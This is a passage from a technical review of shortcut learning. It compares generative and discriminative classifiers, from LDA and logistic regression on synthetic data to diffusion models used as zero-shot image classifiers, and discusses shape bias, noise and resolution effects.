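Here ‖w_min‖ is the size of the weights needed to fit the minority through core features alone, and ‖w_all‖ is the size needed for all examples. If the ratio is 0.04, the spurious feature gets a weight of at least 0.6. Reversing that feature then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example whose margin was 1.

Even without a geometric skew, stopping early leaves some reliance on the spurious feature. The model learns the correlation in the first training steps, when every example contributes equally to the gradient, and later steps remove it very slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the spurious feature's share of the output shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and that the share is larger when the correlation is stronger. Going from a thousand steps to a million only halves 1/ln t. To test this in neural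 networks, they made a balanced dataset and then duplicated its majority examples until there were ten for each minority example. Duplication doesn't change the max-margin solution, but networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the spurious feature.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, study data that also includes noise features. The core feature equals the label y. The spurious feature agrees with y only 90% of the time but is ten times as large (B = 10), and the other 298 features are noise. They trained logistic regression on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Training accuracy was 100%, but test accuracy was below 40%. Test accuracy was about 90% on examples where the spurious feature agreed with the label and about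 30% where it disagreed.

The classifier could have reached zero errors with the core feature alone. But the spurious feature is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and the squared weight is only a hundredth as large. The shortcut fails on about 100 training examples, which the classifier corrects by memorizing their noise. One way to do this is to multiply the noise vector of each of these examples by its label, add up the results, and use a small multiple γ of the sum as weights. This raises the margin of each of the 100 examples by about 298γ. It also shifts the margins of the other 900 up or down at random, typically by 173γ. With more noise features, the increase for the 100 grows faster than the random shifts for the other 900, so memorizing becomes easier.

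The model in this experiment has 300 features and is trained on 1,000 examples, so it is not overparameterized. This distinguishes the result from the earlier finding that larger networks can do worse on minority groups. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution relies more on the spurious feature than on a perfect core feature when the minority is small, there are many noise features and B is large enough.

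They also proposed a remedy that keeps the classifier discriminative. If a model uses only a perfect core feature, all its margins can be equal, whereas the shortcut produces large margins on the majority and small ones on the minority. To encourage equal margins, they designed loss functions that fall until the margin reaches a threshold and then rise. In their linear setting, they proved that a classifier with equal margins uses only the core feature. On several image and text tasks, the new losses matched or beat two-stage methods such as Just Train Twice. This remedy and spectral decoupling are evidence that the log loss causes part of the problem, and discriminative classifiers can replace that loss without modelling p(x|y).

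### Features that are easier to extract

The size of B is an example of availability, which *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines as how easily a model can extract a feature from the input. The paper distinguishes availability from predictivity, which is how often the feature indicates the right label. In Puli and colleagues' data, the core feature is more predictive, but the spurious feature is more available.

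Hermann and colleagues measured how the two interact. They generated a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a spurious feature that was right 90% of the time or less. They mapped both into a 100-dimensional input and enlarged the spurious feature by a chosen factor. Because the two features were correlated within each class, even the best classifier had to rely on both to some extent. The researchers therefore defined a trained network's shortcut bias as the difference between its reliance on the spurious feature and that of LDA, the optimal classifier for these data.

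Networks sometimes relied more on the less predictive feature when it was much larger. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the larger feature. Linear models had very little of this bias, but one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. The effect also appeared in images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where a ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when it covered more of the image, even if the square's colour predicted the label better. This may help explain why backgrounds are common shortcuts.

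The finding about linear models seems to conflict with Puli and colleagues' experiment, in which a linear model relied heavily on an enlarged feature. The difference probably comes from the data. Hermann and colleagues had 3,200 training examples and no separate noise features, and their core feature was wrong for one example in ten, so the classifier could not separate the examples perfectly by memorizing the exceptions. In that case logistic regression has a single best solution, and enlarging a feature only shrinks its weight to match. A feature's size can change the final classifier when many solutions separate the examples and training chooses the one with the smallest weights.

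Availability and predictivity may also be harder to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how often a shortcut label agreed with the true label and found that the shortcut's measured availability rose as the two agreed more often.

### How many examples each classifier needs

All the mechanisms so far matter most when data are limited, which is where generative classifiers have a long-standing theoretical advantage. Ng and Jordan proved that logistic regression needs at most a number of examples proportional to n, the number of features, to come close to its limiting error. Naive Bayes can need only a number proportional to log n. If the number of features rises from 1,000 to 2,000, the first bound doubles and the second grows by 10%. They explain that naive Bayes estimates each feature's distribution separately, so a modest sample can make all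 the estimates roughly right at once. The generative classifier can therefore be more accurate with few training examples, until the discriminative one overtakes it as examples are added.

In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) extended the result to more than two classes and to the log loss that people use in practice. They also tested it on features that pretrained image models extracted from the small photographs in CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. Naive Bayes always approached its limiting accuracy faster, but it led at first and fell behind later only when the models had been pretrained on labelled images.

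Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, doubted that this pattern is reliable. They repeated Ng and Jordan's experiments and added LDA with a full covariance matrix, the version that Li and colleagues use. On eight datasets with continuous features, this version beat logistic regression when there were few training examples and did about as well when there were many. They also pointed out that LDA is more efficient even for large samples if its Gaussian assumptions are true. They concluded that the choice depends on how much one trusts the model of p(x|y).

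These results cannot by themselves explain an advantage on Li and colleagues' data. The log n guarantee requires a fixed fraction of the features to carry information about the label, but only two features in this data do, regardless of the number of noise features. The guarantee also applies to naive Bayes, which estimates one variance per feature, whereas LDA with 1,026 features has to estimate a covariance matrix with 526,851 distinct entries.

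### LDA against logistic regression

Li and colleagues compared the two classifiers on data with one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,024 noise features with a variance of 0.36. They chose LDA because it makes fewer assumptions than naive Bayes. They repeated the experiment with 25 random seeds and varied the number of training examples.

At σ = 0.15, both classifiers had similar in-distribution accuracy. LDA was about equally accurate on majority and minority examples because it gave the spurious feature almost no weight relative to the core feature, even with only 16 training examples. Logistic regression did much worse on the minority because it gave the spurious feature substantial weight until it had thousands of examples. It also put more weight on the noise than LDA did.

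The max-margin argument explains logistic regression's behaviour. An example's noise vector has a squared length of about 1,024 × 0.36 = 369. To raise one example's margin by 1, the classifier needs a squared weight of 1/369 if it uses that example's noise alone, compared with 1 if it uses the core feature. It can therefore memorize hundreds of examples with less squared weight than it would need to use the core feature. A rough calculation for 100 training examples and B = 1 gives the spurious feature about 0.7 times the weight of the core feature. In the exact rule, the ratio is 0.02.

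The researchers then raised σ from 0.15 to 0.6, and LDA did consistently worse than logistic regression, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. They conclude that generative classifiers give more weight to features that consistently agree with the label. LDA gives less weight to a feature that varies a lot within a class, so it favours the core feature only while that feature is reliable.

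The calculation for unlimited data supports this and shows a second cause. Any correct classifier gives a noisier core feature less weight, and the exact rule's weight also falls from 88.9 to 5.6. But LDA also gives the spurious feature twice the weight it should, and so loses 21 points on the minority at σ = 0.6. A generative model that described the spurious feature better would not have this problem.

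Li and colleagues mapped out when each classifier wins by varying B and the variance of the noise, with 32 training examples and several values of σ. They call the resulting charts generalization phase diagrams. The charts have three main regions:

- With strong noise, LDA is usually better both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, because logistic regression overfits the noise.
- With weak noise, logistic regression is better on both, because the noise features are too small to memorize examples with.
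- At moderate noise and suitable values of B, logistic regression is better in-distribution and LDA is better out-of-distribution. The shortcut is strong enough to give logistic regression good average accuracy and to hurt it when the correlation changes.

The reverse of the last case is very rare. As σ increases, LDA relies more on the spurious and noise features. The researchers conclude that there is "no free lunch", because neither classifier is better in every case, even in this simple setting.

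With 32 examples and 1,024 features, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so LDA needs a substitute for Σ⁻¹. The choice of substitute also affects which solution LDA finds. Some of LDA's advantage in these charts, and with 16 examples in the main experiment, could therefore come from the substitute the software uses rather than from modelling p(x|y).

Li and colleagues also assign real datasets to these regions. For example, they place Waterbirds in the region where the generative classifier wins on both measures, and CelebA in the region where each classifier wins on one. They assigned the datasets based on the classifiers' results, not by measuring each dataset's noise or the strength of its spurious feature, so the diagrams don't yet predict which method will win on a new dataset.

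### Neural networks give the opposite result

Kasa and colleagues object that LDA and logistic regression differ in more than their objective. LDA calculates its weights directly from means and covariances, while logistic regression fits them iteratively and may end up with a poor solution. They add that LDA has an inherent advantage when the data match its Gaussian assumptions exactly. The first objection is fair, but the second doesn't fit Li and colleagues' data well, since a spurious feature with two values breaks those assumptions, which makes LDA do worse.

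For a closer comparison, Kasa and colleagues trained two neural networks with the same optimizer and the same rule for when to stop. The discriminative one was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary network of fully connected layers, with 17,410 parameters. The generative one was a masked autoencoder for distribution estimation (MADE), with 18,440. MADE predicts the features one at a time from the label and the features before it:

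p(x|y) = p(x₁|y) × p(x₂|x₁, y) × … × p(x_D|x₁, …, x_(D−1), y)

For each feature it outputs the mean and the spread of a Gaussian. It then classifies an example by Bayes' rule.

Their data resemble Li and colleagues', again with ρ = 0.9, but the spurious feature varies around two centres instead of taking exactly two values. The main version has two noise features. The researchers also varied the number of noise features from 2 to 64, how far the core feature's averages are from zero, and the amount of training data, with five random seeds.

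The MLP outperformed MADE in every reported comparison. Its decision boundary was nearly straight and followed the core feature, while MADE's was curved and favoured the majority. More data did not fully remove MADE's reliance on the shortcut. As the number of noise features grew, MADE's accuracy fell nearly to chance, while the MLP's fell only slightly. When the core feature became more informative relative to the spurious one, the MLP improved and MADE hardly changed.

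Kasa and colleagues then repeated the comparison with transformers. The discriminative transformer processed all the features together, and the generative one predicted them in order. The discriminative transformer again had higher worst-group accuracy. Kasa and colleagues explain the results by the fact that a generative classifier must model the whole input, including the spurious feature and the noise, whereas a discriminative one can ignore whatever it doesn't need to predict the label.

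### Why the two experiments disagree

Kasa and colleagues' explanation cannot be complete. A generative model that describes noise correctly gives it the same probability under both labels, so the noise cancels out, and LDA handled 1,024 noise features in Li and colleagues' experiment. The differences between the two designs suggest other explanations. The diagnosis that follows is inferred from those designs, and neither paper reports it.

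The number of noise features explains part of the disagreement. With only two noise features, the MLP has little it can use to memorize minority examples, so the data fall in or near the region where Li and colleagues also found discriminative training better. But Li and colleagues' account implies that adding noise features should hurt the discriminative classifier most, and Kasa and colleagues found the opposite. Even 64 noise features may be too few for the MLP to memorize much, but that wouldn't explain why MADE collapsed.

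A noisy core feature would also favour the discriminative classifier, as LDA's worse result at σ = 0.6 shows. But LDA improves quickly as the core feature becomes more reliable, because its weight on that feature is proportional to 1/σ². MADE did not improve, so noise in the core feature cannot be the whole reason either.

MADE's output, a single Gaussian for each feature, is a stronger candidate. Within each class, the spurious feature has two peaks, a large one where it agrees with the label and a small one where it conflicts. A single Gaussian can't represent both. The order in which MADE predicts the features doesn't help, because once the label is known, the other features don't indicate which peak an example belongs to. As in LDA, the best single Gaussian has its mean between the peaks and a large variance, and it gives the spurious feature too much weight.

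The effect can be large. Suppose the spurious feature has narrow peaks at −1 and +1, and the core feature has averages of −0.75 and +0.75 (one of the settings Kasa and colleagues used) with an assumed standard deviation of 0.6. A typical core value then contributes 3.1 to the log-odds. The spurious feature should contribute only 2.2, but modeling it with a single Gaussian raises this to 4.4, which outweighs the typical core value. Minority accuracy is 64% for the exact rule and 30% for the best single-Gaussian model, even with unlimited data.

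The transformer experiment doesn't rule this out, because its generative model also predicts each feature with a single Gaussian. The experiment does show that the result holds for another architecture.

Still, the single Gaussian doesn't explain everything Kasa and colleagues observed. The best single-Gaussian model for their data has a straight decision boundary, because the variances are the same in both classes, but MADE's boundary was curved. Noise also shouldn't reduce such a model to guessing. If a simple Gaussian model estimated the means of 64 noise features from 500 examples per class, the errors would typically shift its log-odds by about 0.5, which is small compared with 3.1. MADE therefore seems not to have reached the best fit its outputs allow. It may have overfitted, or training may have ended too early, since the researchers stopped it when validation accuracy stopped improving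 rather than when MADE's predictions of the features did.

Giving MADE a mixture of two Gaussians for each feature, with the data, hidden layers and optimizer unchanged, would test this directly. If its minority accuracy rises to that of the exact rule, the single Gaussian was the main cause. If it stays low, the next step would be to use the likelihood of held-out examples to decide when to stop training, and to compare MADE with a Gaussian model calculated directly from the same training data. Running both versions with 2 to 1,024 noise features, and with σ at 0.15 and 0.6, would also cover the conditions in which LDA won and lost.

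## Shape and texture in conflict: text-to-image models used as classifiers

With Gaussian data, one poor choice of distribution could make a generative classifier fail. Photographs are far harder to model than a few dozen numbers, but a text-to-image model that can draw a cat from the word "cat" has learned something about p(x|y).

Two teams turned text-to-image models into classifiers without training them further. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) describe their method in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, and Clark and Jaini (2023) describe theirs in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*. "Zero-shot" means that the model never trained on labelled examples of the task.

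Later work found that these classifiers identify an object by its shape when its texture suggests a different object. People do the same, but most discriminative networks rely on texture. If texture is a shortcut, this is evidence that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts. But the generative models also differed from the discriminative ones in training data, size and image resolution.

### From noise prediction to a likelihood

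To train a diffusion model, the program takes an image x and mixes it with random Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ × x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε

The timestep t runs from 1 to 1,000. As t rises, ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the image goes from almost intact to almost gone. The network receives the noisy image, the timestep and a caption c, and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the prediction ε̂ and the true noise ε. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

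A classifier needs log p(x|c), the log-likelihood of the picture under each caption. Calculating it exactly would mean adding up every path by which the model could get from pure noise to that picture, which is not feasible. Researchers use a lower bound instead. If q is the noising process and x₁ to x_T are the noisy versions of x, then

log p(x|c) = log E_q[p(x, x₁, …, x_T|c) / q(x₁, …, x_T|x)] ≥ E_q[log (p(x, x₁, …, x_T|c) / q(x₁, …, x_T|x))]

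The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the variational bound, also called the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

The bound splits into one term for each denoising step. Each term compares the model's step with the best possible step for that picture. In the standard version, both are Gaussians with the same spread, so only the distance between their centres matters, and that distance is proportional to the error in the predicted noise. Leaving out one small term, the bound becomes

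C − Σₜ wₜ × E[‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, c)‖²]

Here wₜ is the weight for timestep t, and C does not depend on the caption. A caption that helps the network predict the noise therefore gives the picture a higher likelihood bound. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, the most probable label under Bayes' rule is the one with the highest likelihood. The classifier approximates this choice by picking the label with the lowest error. It may pick a label that does not have the highest likelihood, only because that label's bound is closer to the true value.

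### Classifying one picture

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a timestep and some noise at random, and add the noise to the picture.
2. Run the network once for each label, using a prompt such as "a photo of a cat", and record the squared error of each noise prediction.
3. Repeat with new timesteps and new noise, using the same draws for every label.
4. Average the errors for each label and choose the label with the lowest average.

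Suppose a "picture" has two pixels, with values 1.0 and 0.5. If ᾱₜ is 0.64, the picture is weighted by 0.8 and the noise by 0.6. With noise of (0.5, −1.0), the noisy picture is (1.1, −0.2). Suppose the network predicts noise of (0.4, −0.8) under the prompt "cat" and (0.9, −0.7) under "elephant". The squared errors are 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 for "cat" and 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25 for "elephant". The table adds two more invented draws.

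| Draw | Error under "cat" | Error under "elephant" |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.57 |

The classifier chooses "cat", which has the lower error in every draw. Without shared noise, it might have scored "cat" on the second draw, with an error of 0.90, and "elephant" on the first, with an error of 0.25, and wrongly chosen "elephant". Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues saw this with a photograph of a Great Pyrenees. The error under either of two breed names varied widely with the noise, but the difference between the two errors varied much less. Even with shared draws, the answer can depend on the noise, and *Noise Matters* (2025) looks for noise that makes the answer more stable.

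### Which noise levels count

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues tested single timesteps on photographs of cat and dog breeds and got the highest accuracy near the middle, at about t = 500. With very little noise, the network can probably denoise the picture well whatever the prompt, and with a lot of noise, too little of the picture is left to distinguish a wrong prompt from the right one. But spreading the draws evenly over all timesteps worked better than concentrating them near the middle.

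They also gave every timestep the same weight, although the exact bound weights them differently. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet reached 79.1% accuracy with equal weights and 74.0% with the exact bound. So the score that classifies best is not the closest to the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

Clark and Jaini measure the error in the reconstructed picture instead of the error in the noise. As in FastDiME, a guess about the noise implies a guess about the clean picture, so one error can be calculated from the other. In the two-pixel example, the guess under "cat" implies a clean picture of (1.075, 0.35). Its squared error is 0.028, which is the noise error of 0.05 multiplied by 0.36/0.64. Weighting the noise errors equally is therefore the same as weighting the picture errors by ᾱₜ/(1 − ᾱₜ), which becomes very large when there is little noise.

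Clark and Jaini replaced those weights with exp(−7t), where t runs from 0 to 1. They chose this function because it resembled weights they had fitted to labelled images from CIFAR-100. On Caltech101, a different set of photographs, it raised the accuracy of Google's Imagen from 56.1% to 68.9%, but that of Stable Diffusion only from 71.4% to 73.0%. The weights may also affect how much the classifiers rely on texture, because a little noise hides only fine detail, while heavy noise leaves only the general layout.

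### Cost and accuracy

To classify one picture, a diffusion classifier runs its network once for each combination of label and draw, so 1,000 labels and 250 draws require 250,000 runs, compared with one run for an ordinary classifier.

Most candidate labels for a picture are plainly wrong, and both teams drop these early. For the 37 breeds in the pets dataset, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues scored every breed on 25 draws, then scored the best five on 225 more. That takes 2,050 runs per picture instead of 9,250, and 18 seconds on one graphics card. An ImageNet picture still took about 1,000 seconds with Stable Diffusion, and they tested only 2,000, which would occupy a single card for 23 days at that speed.

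Clark and Jaini drop a label when a statistical test shows that it is unlikely to be chosen. Together with shared noise, this cut the computation by a factor of up to 1,000 on CIFAR-100, but they still don't consider the method a practical classifier. *BiGain* (2026) uses the same decision rule with shared noise and also eliminates labels in stages.

The zero-shot accuracy was respectable for 2023. Stable Diffusion reached 61.4% on ImageNet in one study and 61.9% in the other, and Imagen reached 62.7%. CLIP, a discriminative model that learns to match pictures with captions, scored 75.1% in Clark and Jaini's tests, but 63.4% when given pictures no more detailed than Imagen's.

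The ImageNet-trained diffusion model allows a closer comparison, because the discriminative models were trained on the same images. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues measured its effective robustness, which is how far a model's out-of-distribution accuracy exceeds what its in-distribution accuracy would predict. The diffusion model scored 79.1% on ImageNet, between a ResNet-101 (77.7%) and the transformer ViT-B/16 (81.2%). On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, it scored 30.2%, compared with 4.7% for the ResNet-101 and 20.8% for ViT-B/16. The team estimated its effective robustness on ImageNet-A at 15 to 25 percentage points.

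It showed no such advantage on two other test sets, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. The ImageNet-A result may also be partly due to the selection of its pictures, all of which a ResNet-50 had misclassified. A classifier whose mistakes differ from a ResNet's has an advantage on such pictures, whether or not it uses fewer shortcuts.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made such images with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the style of another. One image shows a cat with elephant skin. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave it a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and the next most probable labels were a lemur and a black swan.

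The team found that when shape and texture conflicted, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly followed texture, while people followed shape. They then trained the same architecture on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet repainted with unrelated styles, and it learned to rely on shape. Both networks were discriminative, so changing the training data was enough to change the preference.

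The standard test has 1,200 cue-conflict images from 16 classes, such as cats, cars and clocks. Its main measure is

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape counts the answers that match the shape and N_texture those that match the texture. The measure ignores all other answers. A model that gives 300 shape answers, 100 texture answers and 800 wrong ones has a shape bias of 75%, although it recognized the shape in only a quarter of the images.

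This loophole doesn't explain the results for diffusion classifiers. Clark and Jaini report that Imagen named the shape in 84.4% of all cue-conflict images, compared with 72.5% for Stable Diffusion and 51.6% for CLIP.

The test images don't fully separate shape from texture. According to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), the texture cue also carries colour and pieces of outline, and people in the original experiments answered by choosing among silhouette-like icons, which may have encouraged them to go by shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows more examples where the "texture" contains recognizable structure. These problems affect comparisons between models less than comparisons with people, since every model sees the same images.

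A more basic problem is that texture may not be a shortcut at all. Elephant skin is part of the elephant, whereas the grass under a cow is background. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture usually indicate the same label. Texture is spurious only if whoever sets the task decides that shape alone determines the label. The test therefore measures which of the two cues a model relies on more, and a model that relies more on shape than texture may still rely on cues outside the object, such as the background.

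### Three text-to-image models against discriminative networks

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti. The first two are diffusion models. Imagen works directly on pixels, and Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture. Parti instead converts a picture into a sequence of tokens and predicts them one at a time from the caption, so it gives an exact likelihood in a single run per label.

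The researchers used 17 datasets of altered pictures. Five each apply a single kind of change: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, pictures repainted in the style of a painting, and the cue-conflict images. The other 12 apply distortions such as blur or noise at different strengths. The researchers compared the generative classifiers with 90 people, who had given 85,120 answers in a laboratory, and with more than 50 discriminative networks.

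They also measured error consistency, which shows whether a model and a person make mistakes on the same pictures. It is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where two observers "agree" on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 70% of the time, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If they actually agree on 70% of the pictures, κ is 0.12/0.42, or about 0.29.

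| Model | Shape bias | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one prompt per label | 80% | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per label | 57% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, trained on 4 billion images | 87% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| ViT-L, trained on ImageNet-21K | 42% | 0.73 | 0.21 |
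| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |

All three generative classifiers had a shape bias within the range for individual people (92% to 99%). No discriminative network in the comparison reached that range.

The three generative classifiers compare much less well on the other measures. ViT-L, with a shape bias of only 42%, had higher out-of-distribution accuracy than any of them, and Parti was barely more accurate than ResNet-50. A high shape bias evidently does not make a classifier robust to these distortions in general. All three generative models also did considerably worse than people on rotated pictures, and only Imagen stood out in error consistency.

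The shape-bias figures depend on the prompts as well as the model. The two rows for CLIP use the same trained network, but changing the prompts raised its shape bias from 57% to 80%. The generative models used one prompt per label, so 80% is the closer comparison.

### Training data and captions

Imagen was trained on about 860 million captioned pictures, roughly 700 times the number of ImageNet photographs used to train ResNet-50. The models in the table also differ in size, architecture and text encoder. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the differences to a single factor.

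Jaini and colleagues also tested two captioning models, which had a higher shape bias than most discriminative networks but a lower one than the text-to-image models. They take this as a hint that generative modelling helps. However, captioning models generate text from a picture, so they classify by modelling p(y|x), as a discriminative classifier does. Their higher shape bias could equally come from the captions or from the nine billion training pairs.

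Li and colleagues (2025) likewise suggest that such results may come from extra pretraining data or from a robustness to altered images specific to diffusion models. To avoid a difference in pretraining data, they trained diffusion models and discriminative networks from scratch on the same data. They also note that resistance to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes designed to fool a classifier, does not carry over to distribution shift.

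### Noise as an explanation

Diffusion models are trained on noisy pictures. Random noise hides fine texture before it hides a large outline, so any network trained this way might come to rely on shape. Jaini and colleagues compared models and found some support for this, since those that did better on blurred pictures tended to have a higher shape bias (a correlation of 0.59).

They then tested the idea directly by training an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet with diffusion-style noise added to the pictures.

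| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Noise in training | 57% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Noise in training and testing | 78% | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Training on noisy pictures raised a discriminative network's shape bias by 36 points, or by 57 points when the test pictures were noisy too. The 57-point increase is the better comparison with a diffusion classifier, which also adds noise to the picture it classifies. By that measure, noise accounts for about four fifths of the gap in shape bias between the standard ResNet-50 and Stable Diffusion. The network trained on noisy pictures also made 300 passes through the data instead of 90, which may have contributed to the increase.

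The higher shape bias did not improve robustness in general. Out-of-distribution accuracy hardly changed when noise was added only in training, and it fell by 13 points when noise was added in testing as well. Noise can't explain Parti's shape bias of 92%, because Parti isn't a diffusion model. Differences in data and scale still might explain it.

### Resolution as an explanation

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler explanation for Imagen's preference for shape over texture. Imagen's classifier receives images of 64 × 64 pixels, while most discriminative networks receive 224 × 224. Shrinking an image acts as a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes.

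They gave the same handicap to a discriminative model, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP), without retraining it. In one test they shrank each picture to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged it again, and in another they blurred it.

| Observer | Shape bias | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 96% | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 60% | 0.78 | 0.28 |
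| OpenCLIP, shrunk and enlarged | 91% | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred | 96% | 0.72 | 0.37 |

Blurring the pictures raised OpenCLIP's shape bias to the human level and its error consistency above Imagen's. A ResNet-101 given blurred pictures reached a shape bias of 80%, slightly higher than the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues had trained and tested with noise. Blur is also a plausible model of human vision in these experiments, because people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, and at such short exposures the eye and early visual processing pass on relatively little fine detail.

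These results seriously weaken shape bias as evidence about shortcuts. OpenCLIP is the same network with the same learned preferences whether or not its input images are blurred. Blurring only removes the cue that would have misled it, much as grey backgrounds raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary networks on Waterbirds. If a model receives images without fine texture, its high shape bias is weak evidence of what it learned from its training objective.

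But Wolff and colleagues showed only that low resolution can produce a shape bias like Imagen's. Showing that it does so in Imagen would require a version of the model that classifies well at high resolution. Imagen's higher-resolution stages don't, because they rely on a small copy of the image and the prompt has little effect on them. Clark and Jaini tested one of these stages, and it scored 16.1% on ImageNet.

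Resolution also doesn't explain the results of the other two models. Stable Diffusion received pictures of 512 × 512 pixels and Parti received 256 × 256, and Wolff and colleagues tested neither model. Noise remains a plausible explanation for Stable Diffusion's result, but Parti's is still unexplained.

Discriminative networks can also learn a shape bias. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pictures that started blurred and changed during training, to imitate how a child's sight develops.

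### Varying only the objective

Comparing finished models can't separate the effect of the training objective from the effects of other differences, such as architecture and data. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept both the same and varied only how much of the training was generative.

They used joint energy-based models, which get two quantities from one network. An ordinary classifier computes a score f_y(x) for each label y, and p(y|x) depends on how the scores compare with each other. A joint energy-based model also uses their overall level, so that a picture with higher scores counts as more probable:

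p(x) ∝ Σ_y exp(f_y(x))

The training objective combines log p(y|x), with weight 1 − α, and log p(x), with weight α. At α = 0 the network is an ordinary discriminative classifier, and at α = 1 it models only the pictures. The researchers rescaled the generative part so that both parts had a comparable influence on training.

Shape bias rose steadily with the generative share and reached nearly 70% in the best mixed models. Chang Ortega and colleagues explain that local texture is often enough to predict a label, while a model of whole pictures also has to represent their overall structure. They did not report shape bias at α = 1 because a network that never learned to classify gives unreliable answers.

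This is better evidence that the objective affects shape bias than the comparison between Imagen and CLIP. But the models near 70% were still partly discriminative, and their shape bias was well below the text-to-image models' 92% or more. Their generative part also models p(x) over all pictures rather than p(x|y) for each class.

The same experiment also compared the parts of a picture that influenced each network with the parts that people had marked as useful for recognizing the object. The match was closest at α = 0.3. With a larger generative share, shape bias kept rising, but the influential regions became less focused on the object.

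### Large regions and the score

A diffusion classifier adds up its errors over the whole picture, so a large region can affect the score more than a small one. Clark and Jaini saw a sign of this in computer-generated pictures of two objects. The models had to choose, for example, between "a yellow sphere" and "a gray sphere" when the sphere was yellow and the other object was grey. Imagen was right 73% of the time and CLIP 53%, where guessing gives 50%. One of Imagen's frequent mistakes was to choose the larger object's colour. Clark and Jaini suspect that when there is a lot of noise, knowing the colour of a large area helps the network predict that area, even if the prompt attaches the colour to the wrong object.

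Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* that a Stable Diffusion classifier depends more than OpenCLIP does on the background, which is the largest region in many photographs.

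## Four image benchmarks: diffusion models trained from scratch

The text-to-image classifiers had learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures that most of the discriminative networks had never seen. Li, Kumar and Pathak removed that difference by training both kinds of classifier from scratch, starting with random parameters and using only the task's training set. Extra pictures therefore can't explain any difference in performance between the two.

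Li and colleagues ran this comparison on four image datasets and one dataset of online comments. The image results are the main evidence for their claim that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts.

### The datasets

For Waterbirds and CelebA, the researchers report worst-group accuracy. In Camelyon17 and FMoW, nobody has recorded which cues might mislead a classifier.

Camelyon17 consists of small patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the classifier decides whether each patch contains tumour tissue. Half of them do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The out-of-distribution test patches come from a hospital that supplied no training patches. *WILDS* (2020), the paper that introduced this version of the dataset, cautions that performance can vary a lot between sources and that Camelyon17 has only one test hospital. A method that does well there might do badly at another hospital.

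The task in FMoW is to classify a building or piece of land in a satellite image by its use, with 62 possible categories. The training set has about 77,000 images. The test images come from later years, and the reported score is the lowest accuracy among five world regions.

### The two kinds of classifier

The generative classifier is a diffusion model that works on compressed images. An encoder turns each 256 × 256-pixel image into a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers per cell, which reduces 196,608 numbers to 4,096. A network with 395 million parameters then learns to predict the noise added to the compressed image, given the label. Training took about three days on one graphics card. Li and colleagues used the default settings for image generation without tuning them.

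Classifying an image from one of the three datasets with two labels took 200 runs of the network, with each of 100 noise samples run under both labels. An FMoW image took 8,200 runs, with 100 samples for each of the 62 labels and another 400 for each of the best five.

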